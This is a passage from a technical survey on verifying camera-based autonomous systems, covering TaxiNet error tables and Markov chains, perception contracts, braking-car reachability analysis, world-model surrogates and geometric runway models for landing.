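Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, removed the network from the analysis as well. They studied a related system from Boeing, whose network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and takes full colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. The limits are 8 metres from the taxiway centreline and 35 degrees of heading error. The controller can only go straight, turn left or turn right.

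They divided the offset into five ranges (centre, near left, far left, near right, far right) and the heading into three. Then they ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing with known aircraft positions and counted how often it put the aircraft in each range. The counts for the heading were as follows.

| True heading | Images | Output "left" | Output "straight" | Output "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
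| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages replace the camera and the network. Together with the controller and a simple model of the motion, they form a Markov chain, a system in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The program PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft exceeds a limit within a given number of steps.

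The published model is small enough to follow by hand. An aircraft on the centreline and heading straight should keep going straight, and it does so with a probability of 61 percent. There is a 27 percent probability that it wrongly turns right, which puts it near the right side and heading right. It should then turn left, and does so with a probability of 76 percent. There is a 20 percent probability that it instead goes straight and drifts to the far right, and an almost 4 percent probability that it turns right again and exceeds the heading limit. The probabilities of all paths that end in failure within three steps add up to 2.6 percent, of which 0.9 percent is for leaving the taxiway and 1.7 percent for turning too far.

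These figures are poor for an aircraft, though this may be largely due to the coarse model, in which a single wrong turn moves the aircraft sideways by a whole range, or about 3 metres. The relative results are more useful. The table shows that TaxiNet performs far better when the aircraft is heading left than when it is heading right, so an engineer can collect more images taken when the aircraft is heading right.

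Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a run-time check, which tests each image while the system operates. From a separate set of images, they extracted rules that link the values of TaxiNet's inner neurons to errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image matches one of these rules, the system discards it and takes another, and after ten discarded images in a row it aborts. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1 percent passed the check. TaxiNet was more accurate on those, and with the new error rates the probability of a failure within three steps falls from 2.6 to 1.2 percent.

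The model treats each new image as an independent draw, so ten failures in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. In practice, when one image fails the check, the next one, taken a moment later from almost the same place, will probably fail for the same reason, so the system would abort much more often.

The method's guarantee, a probability of failure over a fixed number of steps, depends on the same assumption, that the images in operation are independent samples from the distribution that produced the 11,108 images. Persistent errors, such as those from low sun, violate this assumption, and the Markov chain leaves them out because it draws a new error at each step. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that errors in the offset and the heading are unrelated, which they say is for simplicity.

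The percentages are also estimates. Only 398 of the images show an aircraft at the far left. TaxiNet never placed one of these on the right, but at 95 percent confidence the true rate of this error could still be as high as about 0.75 percent. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed confidence intervals for the probability of failure. PRISM computed the probability itself for 29 steps in less than 0.1 seconds, but the tool for the intervals could not get beyond three steps in two hours, and they had to leave out the errors that never occurred in the data. Later work, including *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, builds the uncertainty into the model by giving each transition an interval of probabilities instead of a single value.

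### Separate tables for bright and dark

Keeping a separate table for each lasting condition weakens the assumption of independent errors. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet put the heading into the correct range for 91 percent of the bright images and 54 percent of the dark ones. Much of the difference comes from a consistent bias. When the aircraft was centred and straight in the dark, TaxiNet output "centred, heading left" 621 times and the correct answer 499 times. In bright light the numbers were 44 and 964.

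A scenario in this method is a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, here 20. For each scenario, the analysis produces a matrix A and a list b. A contains the probability of getting from each state to each other state without a failure, and b the probability of failing from each state. A sequence of two scenarios then has

A = A₁A₂  and  b = b₁ + A₁b₂

because the aircraft either fails in the first scenario or survives it and fails in the second. Computing the matrices took 80 seconds on a laptop, and after that any sequence costs almost nothing. The table gives the highest probability of failure over 40 steps, for an aircraft that begins in the stated position with a probability of at least 90 percent.

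| Lighting, 20 steps each | Starts centred and straight | Starts at the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.215 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.452 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| One table for all images | 0.307 | 0.399 |

The last row is for lighting that changes at random with every image. Its figure of 0.307 is ten times the true value for a bright day and little more than half the true value for a dark one. A single table can therefore give results that are too high or too low, even if every percentage in it is exact.

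Often nobody knows in advance how the light will change. Watson and colleagues give a rule for this case. Suppose the aircraft's position at the start satisfies some condition, every scenario fails with a probability of at most ε from there, and the condition holds again at the end of each scenario if there was no failure. Then k scenarios in any order fail with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

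For bright light alone, they proved the premises with ε = 0.01, which limits the probability of failure to at most 9.6 percent over ten scenarios, or 200 steps. For any mixture of bright and dark, they needed ε = 0.306, and the bound reaches 84 percent after five scenarios, which is too weak to support a safety case. The rule works better if a system can avoid failure altogether. In a second study, of a model racing car with a laser scanner, they found starting conditions from which the car passes any number of straight track segments with a failure probability of zero.

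The method still depends on someone who knows which conditions matter and has images of each. It treats successive errors within a scenario as independent, and dusk must be classed as either bright or dark. Watson and colleagues advise taking the absolute probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are so abstract.

### Working backward to the errors the system can tolerate

A perception contract reverses the order of the analysis, starting with the safety requirement and working out which readings would be good enough to meet it. The underlying idea is that some perception errors matter much more to the closed loop than others (Katz, 2023, *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*).

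For the Cessna, a contract follows almost directly from the steering law. Suppose the offset reading is never wrong by more than a metres, and the heading reading never by more than b degrees. If both are constantly too high by the full amount, the aircraft settles where the law gives a steering angle of zero while it heads straight:

0.74 (p + a) + 0.44 b = 0,  so  p = −(a + 0.59 b)

Errors that change over time could do more damage, as they did in the tracker's filter. But the steering law damps the motion well. For small angles and continuous steering, no sequence of errors pushes an aircraft that starts straight on the centreline more than about 1 percent further out than the constant one. It therefore stays on the runway if

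a + 0.59 b ≤ 9.9

The estimated offset could be wrong by as much as 4 metres and the estimated heading by as much as 9 degrees at the same time, in every image, and the aircraft would still stay on the runway. The calculation uses no images or probabilities, and it does not show whether a given network stays within these limits.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, compute such limits automatically and then measure how often a real network keeps to them. Their examples are a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of crops, but the car has the same two quantities to estimate as the taxiing aircraft. Its safety argument is that the combined error in offset and heading must never grow from one step to the next. They divide the states into cells and proceed in three stages:

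1. Fit a linear function to the network's outputs in the cell. This captures its typical output, including any bias.
2. Find the reading closest to this typical output that would make the controller break the safety argument.
3. Allow all readings that are closer than that.

The contract is constructed so that the car is safe as long as every reading is within the allowed distance. The computation took 5 to 23 minutes for 40 to 160 cells. Hsieh and colleagues tested the contract on at least 300 simulated images per cell. In some parts of the state space, more than 90 percent of the readings were within the allowed distance. 300 images are enough to be 90 percent confident that the true share in a cell is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured share.

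The worst results came from the safest place. When the car is in the middle of its lane and perfectly aligned, there is no error left to reduce, so almost any misreading makes the error grow and breaks the contract. Hsieh and colleagues point out that this hardly matters for safety, but it means that the contract is stricter than necessary there. They also warn against treating the measured share as the probability that the car is safe. Even if 90 percent of readings keep to the contract, the chance that 20 independent ones all do is only 12 percent, while a single violation may be harmless. (Conformal prediction offers another way to attach a probability to measured errors.)

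In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues derived the contract for TaxiNet with an algorithm that needs no data. The algorithm starts from a finite model of the controller and the aircraft's motion, and lets the network output anything. It first confirms that the aircraft is safe if all readings are correct. Then it traces every failure back to the last reading that could have prevented it, and forbids the readings that made the failure unavoidable. The result is the weakest possible assumption, meaning that a network keeps the modelled aircraft safe if and only if it satisfies the assumption.

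With three ranges for the offset and three for the heading, the computation took 0.08 seconds. With 101 ranges for the offset, the model had 92,709 states and the computation took 82 seconds. The size of TaxiNet does not affect the computation time, because the computation does not use TaxiNet.

Some of the resulting requirements are easy to read. If the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right and heading more than 11.66 degrees to the right, the network may output "right, heading right", "right, heading straight" or "centre, heading right". The last two are wrong, but all three cause a left turn, and only a left turn prevents a failure at the next step of the model. A network can be trained or tested against this requirement, which is less strict than requiring the correct answer every time.

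TaxiNet does not reliably meet the assumption. At the error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues measured on Boeing's images, its output causes the necessary left turn in about 74 percent of cases, if errors in offset and heading are independent. They consider it infeasible to prove formally that a network satisfies the whole assumption. The network is large, and the proof would also need a mathematical description of the camera and its surroundings, which the contract was supposed to make unnecessary.

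### How far the proofs reach towards the real camera

Each of these proofs concerns a replacement for the camera, but the aircraft will use a real one. Researchers raise this objection to one another's work. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* lists the image generator of Katz and colleagues among the methods that provide no guarantees. That is correct for the real camera but harsh, since Katz and colleagues do prove something about the controller's network and state that the guarantee is only as strong as the generator. Their generator imitates a flight simulator, which itself imitates the real runway.

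Katz and colleagues reply by measuring the distance between training images and generated ones. This reply would be more convincing if the proof also covered all images within a certain distance r of a generated one. The proof would then apply to whatever share of new camera images fell within that distance. They mention combining generated images with added noise as future work. This would make verification harder, because the noise brings back the 128 pixel inputs that the generator had removed. Others have tried to improve the camera's replacement, either with world models, which are generators that also learn how scenes change, or with equations where the geometry of the scene is known.

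The error table is more closely tied to the deployed system, since its numbers come from the actual network and involve no artificial images. More images make the numbers more precise, and separate tables can account for known differences in lighting. Neither the table nor the generator's proof protects against conditions that nobody sampled, but the proof covers every state in a cell and every image in the generator's range. The table contains only averages over the images in the data, and a narrow set of positions where TaxiNet always fails would barely change those averages.

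Contracts meet the objection most directly, because their proofs assume nothing about the camera. They don't prove that the network keeps to the contract, but the system can check this in part while it operates. It usually can't check a reading against the true position, since the aircraft uses the network because it doesn't know its position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also generated an assumption that refers only to the sequence of outputs, and the system aborts if the outputs break it. Using PRISM, they confirmed that the modelled aircraft with this monitor never exceeds a limit, whatever the images contain. The guarantee still requires that the model of the motion is right and that aborting is safe. Aborting is plausibly safe for an aircraft that can stop on a taxiway.

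The drawback is that the aircraft stops often. The monitor can't distinguish a necessary turn from a mistaken one, so it requires a left turn after every right turn from the centreline. With TaxiNet's measured error rates, the chance of an abort within the first two steps is about 8 percent, and Păsăreanu and colleagues found that it approaches 100 percent as the horizon grows. It grew much more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. With such a monitor, the aircraft's safety depends on the monitor and the model of the motion, and the network's accuracy determines how long the aircraft can taxi before it has to stop.

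## Emergency braking by camera: the price of deciding every case

The taxiing proofs replaced the camera with a generator of tiny grey images, and the aircraft updated its steering angle only once a second. A car that brakes by camera updates its braking more often, and its images and networks are larger. For one version of such a car, researchers now have an answer for every starting state, after about 1,000 hours of computation on a graphics processor.

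### The benchmark

Cai, Fan and Bak use the car and stopped obstacle from the first section in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. Twenty times a second, a perception network uses a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels to estimate the distance to the obstacle. Another network combines this estimate with the car's true speed and outputs a braking command u between 0 and 1. An image generator replaces the camera.

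Akinwande and colleagues read the braking constants from the published model. The car decelerates at 2.53 + 5.40u metres per second squared, so it slows down even if the network doesn't brake. The starting states cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, divided into a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. The horizon is 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, just long enough for the fastest car to come to rest without braking. Every car therefore stops within the horizon, and verification must determine whether it stops before the obstacle.

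### Composition and unrolling

The cell-by-cell method that Katz and colleagues used for taxiing loses precision twice at every step. It first combines every action within the bounds with every state in the cell, then rounds the result up to whole cells.

Cai and colleagues use composition to reduce the loss from mixing states and actions. They attach the equations of motion to the networks as a final layer, so the verifier bounds the next state directly. Unrolling joins two or three copies of the whole loop end to end, so the verifier rounds to whole cells only after the last copy.

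The slowest, most distant cars show why the rounding matters. A car starting in the last cell is at least 59.4 metres from the obstacle and moves at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Even without braking, it rolls less than 3 centimetres before it stops. But after one step it may have crossed 1.5 centimetres into the next cell and still be moving, so the method marks that entire cell as reachable. The next step starts from the edge of that cell nearest the obstacle and enters the cell after it. After about a hundred steps, the marked region reaches the obstacle.

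Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe by analysing single steps. They proved 384 cells safe by unrolling two steps and 2,669 by unrolling three, but stopped there because the joined network became too slow to analyse. Simulations found failures in another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 unresolved.

A controller that decides less often was easier to verify, because the car moves further between decisions and the rounding matters less. At ten decisions a second, 7.4 percent of the cells remained unresolved, and at five a second, 3.5 percent did. The slower controllers were also slightly less safe. The number of cells with a failure rose from 3,463 with the faster controller to 3,521 at ten decisions a second and 3,617 at five.

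Unrolling can also increase computing time quickly. For the taxiing aircraft, α,β-CROWN could not bound the tangent in the equation of motion, so Cai and colleagues used a tool that analyses the network exactly. With two-step unrolling, the region in which the aircraft settles shrank to 240 cells, compared with 661 for the older method. But the computing time rose from 51 hours for single steps to 3,955 hours for two.

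### Five analyses for each cell

Akinwande and colleagues kept the same car, networks and image generator, and combined five kinds of analysis:

1. Falsification simulates 5,000 random starts per cell, with random variations of the images. The program recalculates every apparent collision in higher precision. One confirmed collision makes the whole cell falsified, even if most of its states are safe.
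2. Forward analysis bounds the images that the generator can produce, then the braking, then the next state, and repeats this step after step. It succeeds once the highest possible speed is zero or less, and fails if the lowest possible distance reaches zero first. The program also tunes the slopes of its linear bounds, like α in the two-neuron example.
3. Refinement divides an undecided cell into 2 × 2, 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 pieces and analyses each piece separately. Three stubborn cells needed 12 × 12.
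4. Symbolic analysis is a form of unrolling. It bounds several steps at once and so keeps track of how the states at different steps depend on each other.
5. Backward analysis computes the states from which the car could still hit the obstacle. If the forward calculation has reached a set that contains none of these states, the cell is safe.

To see how the last one helps, suppose forward analysis has shown that the car is at least 12 metres from the obstacle and moving at no more than 7 metres per second. Without any braking, it would stop within 10 metres. No later image can cause a collision, so the forward calculation can stop before the end of the horizon, where its bounds would be much looser.

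The table compares the results on the grey version. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor.

| | Cai and colleagues | Akinwande and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 2,669 | 6,536 |
| Falsified | 3,463 | 3,464 |
| Unresolved | 3,868 | 0 |
| GPU-hours | 374 | 1,043 |

The two computing times are not directly comparable. Akinwande and colleagues used H100 processors, while Cai and colleagues added up times from several machines with different, unnamed processors. Their text also links the 374 hours to the controller that decides ten times a second, whereas the cell counts in the table are for the one that decides twenty times a second.

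The newer procedure took less than 10 GPU-hours for the 2,669 cells that the older method had already verified, and about 1,030 for the 3,868 it had left open. All but one of those 3,868 turned out to be safe, so the older method had failed to verify them because its bounds were loose, not because the car was unsafe. The first 80 percent of all cells took about 160 GPU-hours, an average of little more than one minute per cell, and the last fifth took about 880, an average of 26 minutes per cell.

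Forward analysis verified 2,208 cells, tuning and refinement another 551, and backward analysis 3,774. Symbolic analysis decided only three, which is surprising because unrolling had been the main advance of the earlier work. Akinwande and colleagues say they don't yet know why it decided so few.

The word "verified" needs a qualification, because the program computes its bounds in single precision and Akinwande and colleagues don't claim that these bounds are sound against rounding errors inside the software library they use.

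### How many cells depend on the camera

Some of these cells would be safe with any network, and in others no network could prevent a collision. The braking constants are enough to estimate how many. A car with speed v and constant deceleration a stops after about

v²/(2a) + 0.025v

metres, where the second term comes from the steps of 0.05 seconds. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 20 metres without braking (a = 2.53) and 6.6 metres with full braking (a = 7.93).

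Applying this formula to the worst corner of each cell shows that the car always stops in time without braking in about 3,780 cells. About 3,300 others contain a starting state from which even full braking is too late. In the remaining 2,900 or so (29 percent), the outcome depends on the networks' outputs for the images.

By this estimate, the controller brakes almost as well as the car allows. Even a perfect controller would fail somewhere in about 3,300 cells, so only about 150 of the 3,464 falsified cells can be attributed to the networks.

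By this estimate, 3,780 cells need no braking, almost exactly as many as the 3,774 that backward analysis decided. Akinwande and colleagues don't describe the decided cells this way, but the two sets are probably the same. They report that backward analysis decided all 2,669 cells that the older method had verified. If the two sets match, then at 20 decisions a second the older method verified no cells in which the car needed its camera. The newer procedure's main achievement is then the remaining 2,760 or so verified cells, and nearly all of the 1,043 GPU-hours went into them.

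### A world model with a sun

The proof for the grey version covers only a small part of the images its generator can produce. The generator takes four numbers besides the distance. During training, these came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, but the proof allows each to vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. The chance that four random draws all fall within these limits is about 4 in a billion. The numbers also have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which weather or lighting the proof includes.

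Akinwande and colleagues therefore built a different perception surrogate, a stochastic world model that turns the state and one or more physical quantities into an image. For the colour version of the benchmark, the only such quantity is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof covers every image the model produces for any sun height in that range, even if the sun jumps from one image to the next, as the dashes on the runway can.

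The model first turns the state into a coarse pattern of 4 by 4 points, then doubles the resolution three times. It uses the sun input only near the end, to rescale and shift whole channels of the image, so the sun changes the appearance of shapes that the state has already determined.

A verifier needs linear bounds for each of these operations. The rescaling is the awkward one, because it multiplies a number x that depends on the sun by a number y that depends on the state. If x is at least l and y is at least m, then (x − l)(y − m) cannot be negative, and so

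xy ≥ mx + ly − lm

The right-hand side is linear in x and y. The upper limits of x and y give similar inequalities, and together they enclose the product.

Akinwande and colleagues recorded 13,056 images over 240 drives in CARLA, a driving simulator, to train the colour model. Training took about 30 seconds. They then compared images from the world models and the older image generators with simulator images that were not in the world models' training data.

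| Scene | Surrogate | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, grey | image generator | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing, grey | world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | image generator | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | world model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | image generator | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
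| Braking, colour | world model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The pixel error is the root mean square difference on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Structural similarity compares local patterns of light and dark, and is 1 for identical images.

The setup of the braking comparison favours the world models. The colour model received the true height of the sun for each image, while the generators had their extra numbers fixed at the middle of the range. The test images also came from the same set of drives as the world models' training images, whereas Cai and colleagues have not published their generators' training images. The taxiing result is more convincing because the generator there was trained on the test images and still did worse.

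Only one version of the braking benchmark has an answer for every cell. It uses the grey image generator, which has the lowest structural similarity in the table. The world models are closer to the simulator, but Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their surrogate to the camera it replaces. They measured its accuracy only on simulated images.

### Colour images and attention layers

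A colour image has 3,072 values, compared with 1,024 for a greyscale one. The colour generator of Cai and colleagues also contains attention layers, and its verification problem did not fit in the memory of an H100. Akinwande and colleagues used the world model instead, and in 550 GPU-hours they verified 4,677 cells and falsified 3,498. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825.

That is more than 80 percent of the cells, but most of them are the easy ones. The car and its brakes are the same, so the camera again matters in roughly 2,900 cells. If all the unresolved cells are among these, the procedure has decided little more than a third of the 2,900. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that verifying the whole colour version would take about 3,600 GPU-hours, assuming that the last fifth takes proportionally as long as it did for the grey version.

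They also had to replace the benchmark's perception network, which contains attention layers, with a simpler convolutional one. To measure how much this helped, they gave three perception networks about 10 GPU-hours each. All three started with the same 100 cells, where the car must brake but full braking is always enough.

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average error in distance |
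|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Original size, with attention | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.17 m |

Attention layers raised the verification time per cell from about 5 minutes to 11 in networks of similar size and accuracy. The original network took almost an hour per cell, but its error is less than half that of the other networks. Choosing the network that is easiest to verify would therefore produce a car that judges distances less accurately. The proof may still be worth more than the lost accuracy if the safety margin is large enough to cover the larger error.

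Cai and colleagues' earlier results show a similar increase. At ten decisions a second, their colour version with attention layers took 3,609 hours and the grey version took 374. The colour version also has 22 convolutional layers instead of 8, so these figures don't separate the effect of colour from that of the attention layers.

The pixels are not inputs of the joined network, so their number affects the resources needed for verification only indirectly. More pixels mean more neurons for the verifier to bound and more memory use. A full high-definition colour image has about 6.2 million values, roughly 2,000 times as many as each image here.

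### World models without variation

A surrogate's extra inputs also loosen the bounds. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed these inputs in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*. Their world model produces one image for each state. Part of its training penalises differences between the controller's outputs for the real and generated images, so the model learns to be most accurate where errors would change the controller's action.

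In a later version, with grey images of 96 by 96 pixels, this model reproduced the images better than a generator with extra inputs and gave reachable sets between 2 and 637 times smaller. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a model leaves out the variation that makes verification with cameras hard. The objection matters little for most of the systems that Geng and colleagues studied, such as a simulated pendulum, where the position of the object determines the whole image. On a road, a camera can record very different images at the same distance, and a proof that assumes one image per distance covers only one of them.

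Geng and colleagues also measured where the looseness in their bounds comes from. When the starting range was small, the image model and the controller together accounted for 36 to 62 percent of it, depending on the system. When the range was ten times as wide in each variable, their share rose to between 83 and 96 percent. The equations of motion contributed the rest. The camera is therefore the main reason a verifier has to cut the starting states into such small pieces. An alternative is to use a method that computes tighter bounds. One such method shrank the bounds for a braking car by almost two thirds, but across the systems it took 53 to 70 times as long.

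### More than two state variables

The braking benchmark has only two state variables. With 100 divisions per variable, simple arithmetic gives

100² = 10⁴ cells for two variables and 100⁴ = 10⁸ cells for four.

The grey version took 1,043 GPU-hours for 10,000 cells, an average of about 6 minutes per cell. At that rate, 10⁸ cells would take more than 10 million GPU-hours, or over a year on a thousand GPUs. The actual time could be longer or shorter, because the average depends on how many cells are easy. Adding a Kalman filter to the braking car brings the number of variables to seven and the number of cells to 10¹⁴.

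A verifier can avoid such a grid by starting with large pieces and splitting only those it can't decide. Halving a piece in each of four variables would create 16 new ones, so Geng and colleagues split only the variable that most changes the controller's actions over the run. They tested this on a braking car with four variables: distance, speed, brake strength and deceleration without braking. The last two don't appear in the camera images, but they change the distance and therefore the later images. More than half of the splits were on these two variables.

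After 800 seconds, this method had left 56 percent of the starting range undecided, compared with 87 percent for uniform splitting. The range covered only distances from 6 to 8 metres and speeds from 6 to 6.4 metres per second, an area of less than five cells in the benchmark of Cai and colleagues. But 800 seconds is a short time, and the car also had to stop within 3.5 metres of the obstacle, a requirement that about a fifth of the starting states violate. For a pole balanced on a cart, which also has four variables, the undecided share fell from 27 to 8 percent.

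*Closing the Loop* goes further by applying branch and bound to all steps of the loop together. The verifier can halve the range of a variable at any step, not only at the start, or fix a single neuron of the controller as on or off. It encloses nonlinear equations of motion between linear bounds, and each split tightens only the bounds that involve the split variable. This concentrates computation on the steps and variables with loose bounds, although the number of pieces still grows exponentially in the worst case. Akinwande and colleagues use parts of this method in their refinement but still start from the uniform grid of 10,000 cells.

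## Landing by camera: using the geometry of the scene

Nobody can prove that the image generators trained for taxiing and braking match the camera. For landing, a verifier can calculate what the runway looks like from any position without training a model, because the runway is flat, its shape is known, and standard geometry describes how a camera projects a known point onto its sensor.

### From a runway corner to a pixel

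The calculation uses the pinhole camera model, in which light passes through a single point and travels in a straight line to the sensor. If the camera points straight ahead, a point X metres to its right, h metres below it and d metres in front of it appears at

column = u + f X / d  and  row = v + f h / d

where (u, v) is the centre of the image, rows count downward, and f is the focal length measured in pixels.

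For example, a camera with a focal length of 250 pixels produces an image of 200 by 200 pixels. The aircraft is on the centreline, 60 metres above the runway and 1,000 metres short of it, and the near right corner of the runway is 20 metres to the right of the aircraft. The corner appears in column 100 + 250 · 20/1,000 = 105 and row 100 + 250 · 60/1,000 = 115.

If the height can be anything from 50 to 70 metres and the distance anything from 900 to 1,100 metres, the column lies between 104.5 and 105.6 and the row between 111.4 and 119.4, so the corner falls somewhere in a block of 2 by 9 pixels. This block is an over-approximation. It includes, for example, the pixel in column 104 and row 119, where the corner could appear only if the aircraft were more than 76 metres up.

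Pitch complicates this because tilting the camera by one degree moves the corner by about 4.4 rows, as much as a 17-metre change in height does, so the position of one corner isn't enough to distinguish them. Adding the far end of a 3,000-metre runway resolves the ambiguity. At a distance of 4,000 metres, the same change in height moves the far end by only one row, while the tilt still moves it by more than four.

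### A camera made of ReLU neurons

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) turns this geometry into a neural network whose weights are determined by the camera and the runway. As in the taxiing proof, this network is joined to the controller's network so that an ordinary verifier can analyse both together.

The projection divides by distance, which a ReLU network can't do exactly. They therefore described the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image, instead of by height, distance and pitch. The remaining task is to decide which pixels the edge passes through.

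A pixel is on if the runway edge crosses one of its four sides. Two line segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other, which comes down to comparing the signs of two pairs of numbers. For numbers a and b, the expression

|a| + |b| − |a + b|

is zero if they have the same sign and positive if they have opposite signs. Because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a few neurons can compute it. The whole test takes 68 neurons per pixel for each runway edge. For the 16 by 16 images in the experiment and two edges, that makes 34,816 neurons, compared with 256 in the controller. At 640 by 480 pixels, it would be about 42 million.

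Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that this network produces the same images as the pinhole camera. The same pixels do light up, but their values can differ. For a = 3 and b = −2, the expression above gives 4, while the camera outputs only zeros and ones. No ReLU network can reproduce the camera's output exactly, because ReLU networks compute continuous functions and a pixel's value jumps from 0 to 1. Strictly, the proof is therefore about a controller that receives the network's values rather than the camera's.

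The verification has three stages:

1. Divide the states, in image coordinates, into 16³ = 4,096 cells. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft could be one step later if the controller's command varies by at most μ from its command at the centre of the cell.
2. Raise μ for as long as the aircraft still satisfies the requirement.
3. Use a verifier to check, cell by cell, that the joined network's command really varies by no more than μ.

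Building and checking the model in the first two stages took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds for each value of μ. The third stage took an average of 76 seconds per cell, or about 86 hours for all 4,096. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report running times for 100 random cells and for the first 500, and conclude that the controller is safe.

The property they proved is weak. The aircraft must stay out of a region around a height of 200 metres, a distance of 800 metres and a pitch of 1 radian, or 57 degrees. The proof covers 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, in which the aircraft flies 50 metres, whereas the landing they show takes about 1,000 steps. The final value of μ was 1.1 radians per second, so the requirement holds even if the commanded pitch rate varies by 63 degrees per second within a cell, which means it barely constrains the controller. The framework can also handle stronger requirements, such as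 touching down before the end of the runway, but the experiment doesn't include one.

### Scenes with several moving parts

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) handles scenes more complex than two straight lines, in which several objects move differently. One example is Acrobot, a simulated pair of linked arms. When the first arm turns, its image rotates about a fixed point. The second arm's image rotates by its own angle and shifts with the end of the first arm.

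Their method cuts the scene into layers, one per object, each with a mask that marks the object's pixels. An existing tool, DeepG, then bounds every pixel of every layer. For angles between 40 and 45 degrees, say, it finds two linear functions of the angle that enclose the pixel's value throughout that range. To recombine the layers, the method stacks them over the background. With one object, each pixel is

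(1 − α) · background + α · object

where α is the mask's value there. If the background is white (1), the object black (0) and α between 0.2 and 0.6, the pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.8. These bounds then serve as the controller's input in an ordinary forward reachability analysis.

The experiments cover Acrobot, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, with six-layer controllers. The largest colour images are 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 values, about ten times as many as in the braking benchmark. The table gives the time in seconds to bound the image alone, excluding the controller and the motion.

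| Image size | Pendulum | Pole on a cart | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.12 | 2.48 | 2.34 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.36 | 4.83 | 4.92 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.13 | 5.96 | 6.03 |
| 100 × 100 | 4.32 | 17.28 | 26.20 |

The computation took 7 to 36 times as long for images with a hundred times as many pixels, which is encouraging. The results over several steps are weaker. Estornell and colleagues computed reachable sets that became looser with every step, and they didn't use them to prove a safety requirement. At each step they combine every action in the range with every state in the set, which causes the same loss of precision that composition was meant to reduce in the braking benchmark. The bounds were also looser for larger images, especially for Acrobot, but this may be because each image size had its own controller.

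These scenes suit the method because the state determines every pixel and the objects are flat shapes that can be cut out once. Estornell and colleagues note that a real scene would also need a guarantee that the simulation matches it. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) bounds the images of much richer scenes over a continuous range of camera positions. It represents a scene as three-dimensional Gaussians, which are soft blobs with a colour and an opacity. These blobs are usually fitted to photographs, so the proof would again depend on how well a learned model matches reality.

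### From the image back to the aircraft

The same geometry can be used in reverse, to work out from the image where the aircraft could be. Suppose the camera sees the runway corner in column 105 and row 115, and the pitch is known to be zero. The column implies a distance between 833 and 1,000 metres, and the row implies a height between 0.06 and 0.064 times the distance. Only a thin strip of the earlier box, which covered heights from 50 to 70 metres and distances from 900 to 1,100 metres, meets both conditions. The strip has less than a tenth of the box's area, and the aircraft must be inside it if the camera model is right.

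This guarantees the correctness of perception itself and provides the proved limit on each measurement's error that was missing for the aerial tracker.

*Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) uses the idea to check an unverified network's state estimates. The method divides the possible states into regions and calculates which pixels the runway could light up from each one. To test a region against an image, the system blanks out all other pixels and checks whether the rest form lines that the runway could produce from that region. The region that passes contains the true state. If the network's estimate lies in that region, the system keeps it; otherwise it uses the region's centre.

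The paper tests this with a model runway 20 centimetres wide and an event-based camera, whose pixels respond to changes in brightness and so pick out edges. Preparing 27 regions took about 9 hours. The system then processed 1,320 images of 640 by 480 pixels. The paper gives the error for two of them, 0.078 and 0.045, treating metres and radians as the same unit. Height, distance and pitch each varied by only 0.2, which makes these errors less impressive. An estimator that always answered with the middle of each range would never have been off by more than 0.17.

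*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) reports a larger test. The method estimates the camera's full pose (three position coordinates and three angles) without a trained network. Before the flight, it divides all poses into boxes and computes the pixels that a runway marking could cover from each box. During the flight, it discards every box that is inconsistent with the image. It then shrinks each remaining box, as in the example above, by requiring each corner of the marking to lie in a lit pixel. The result is a set of poses that must contain the true one.

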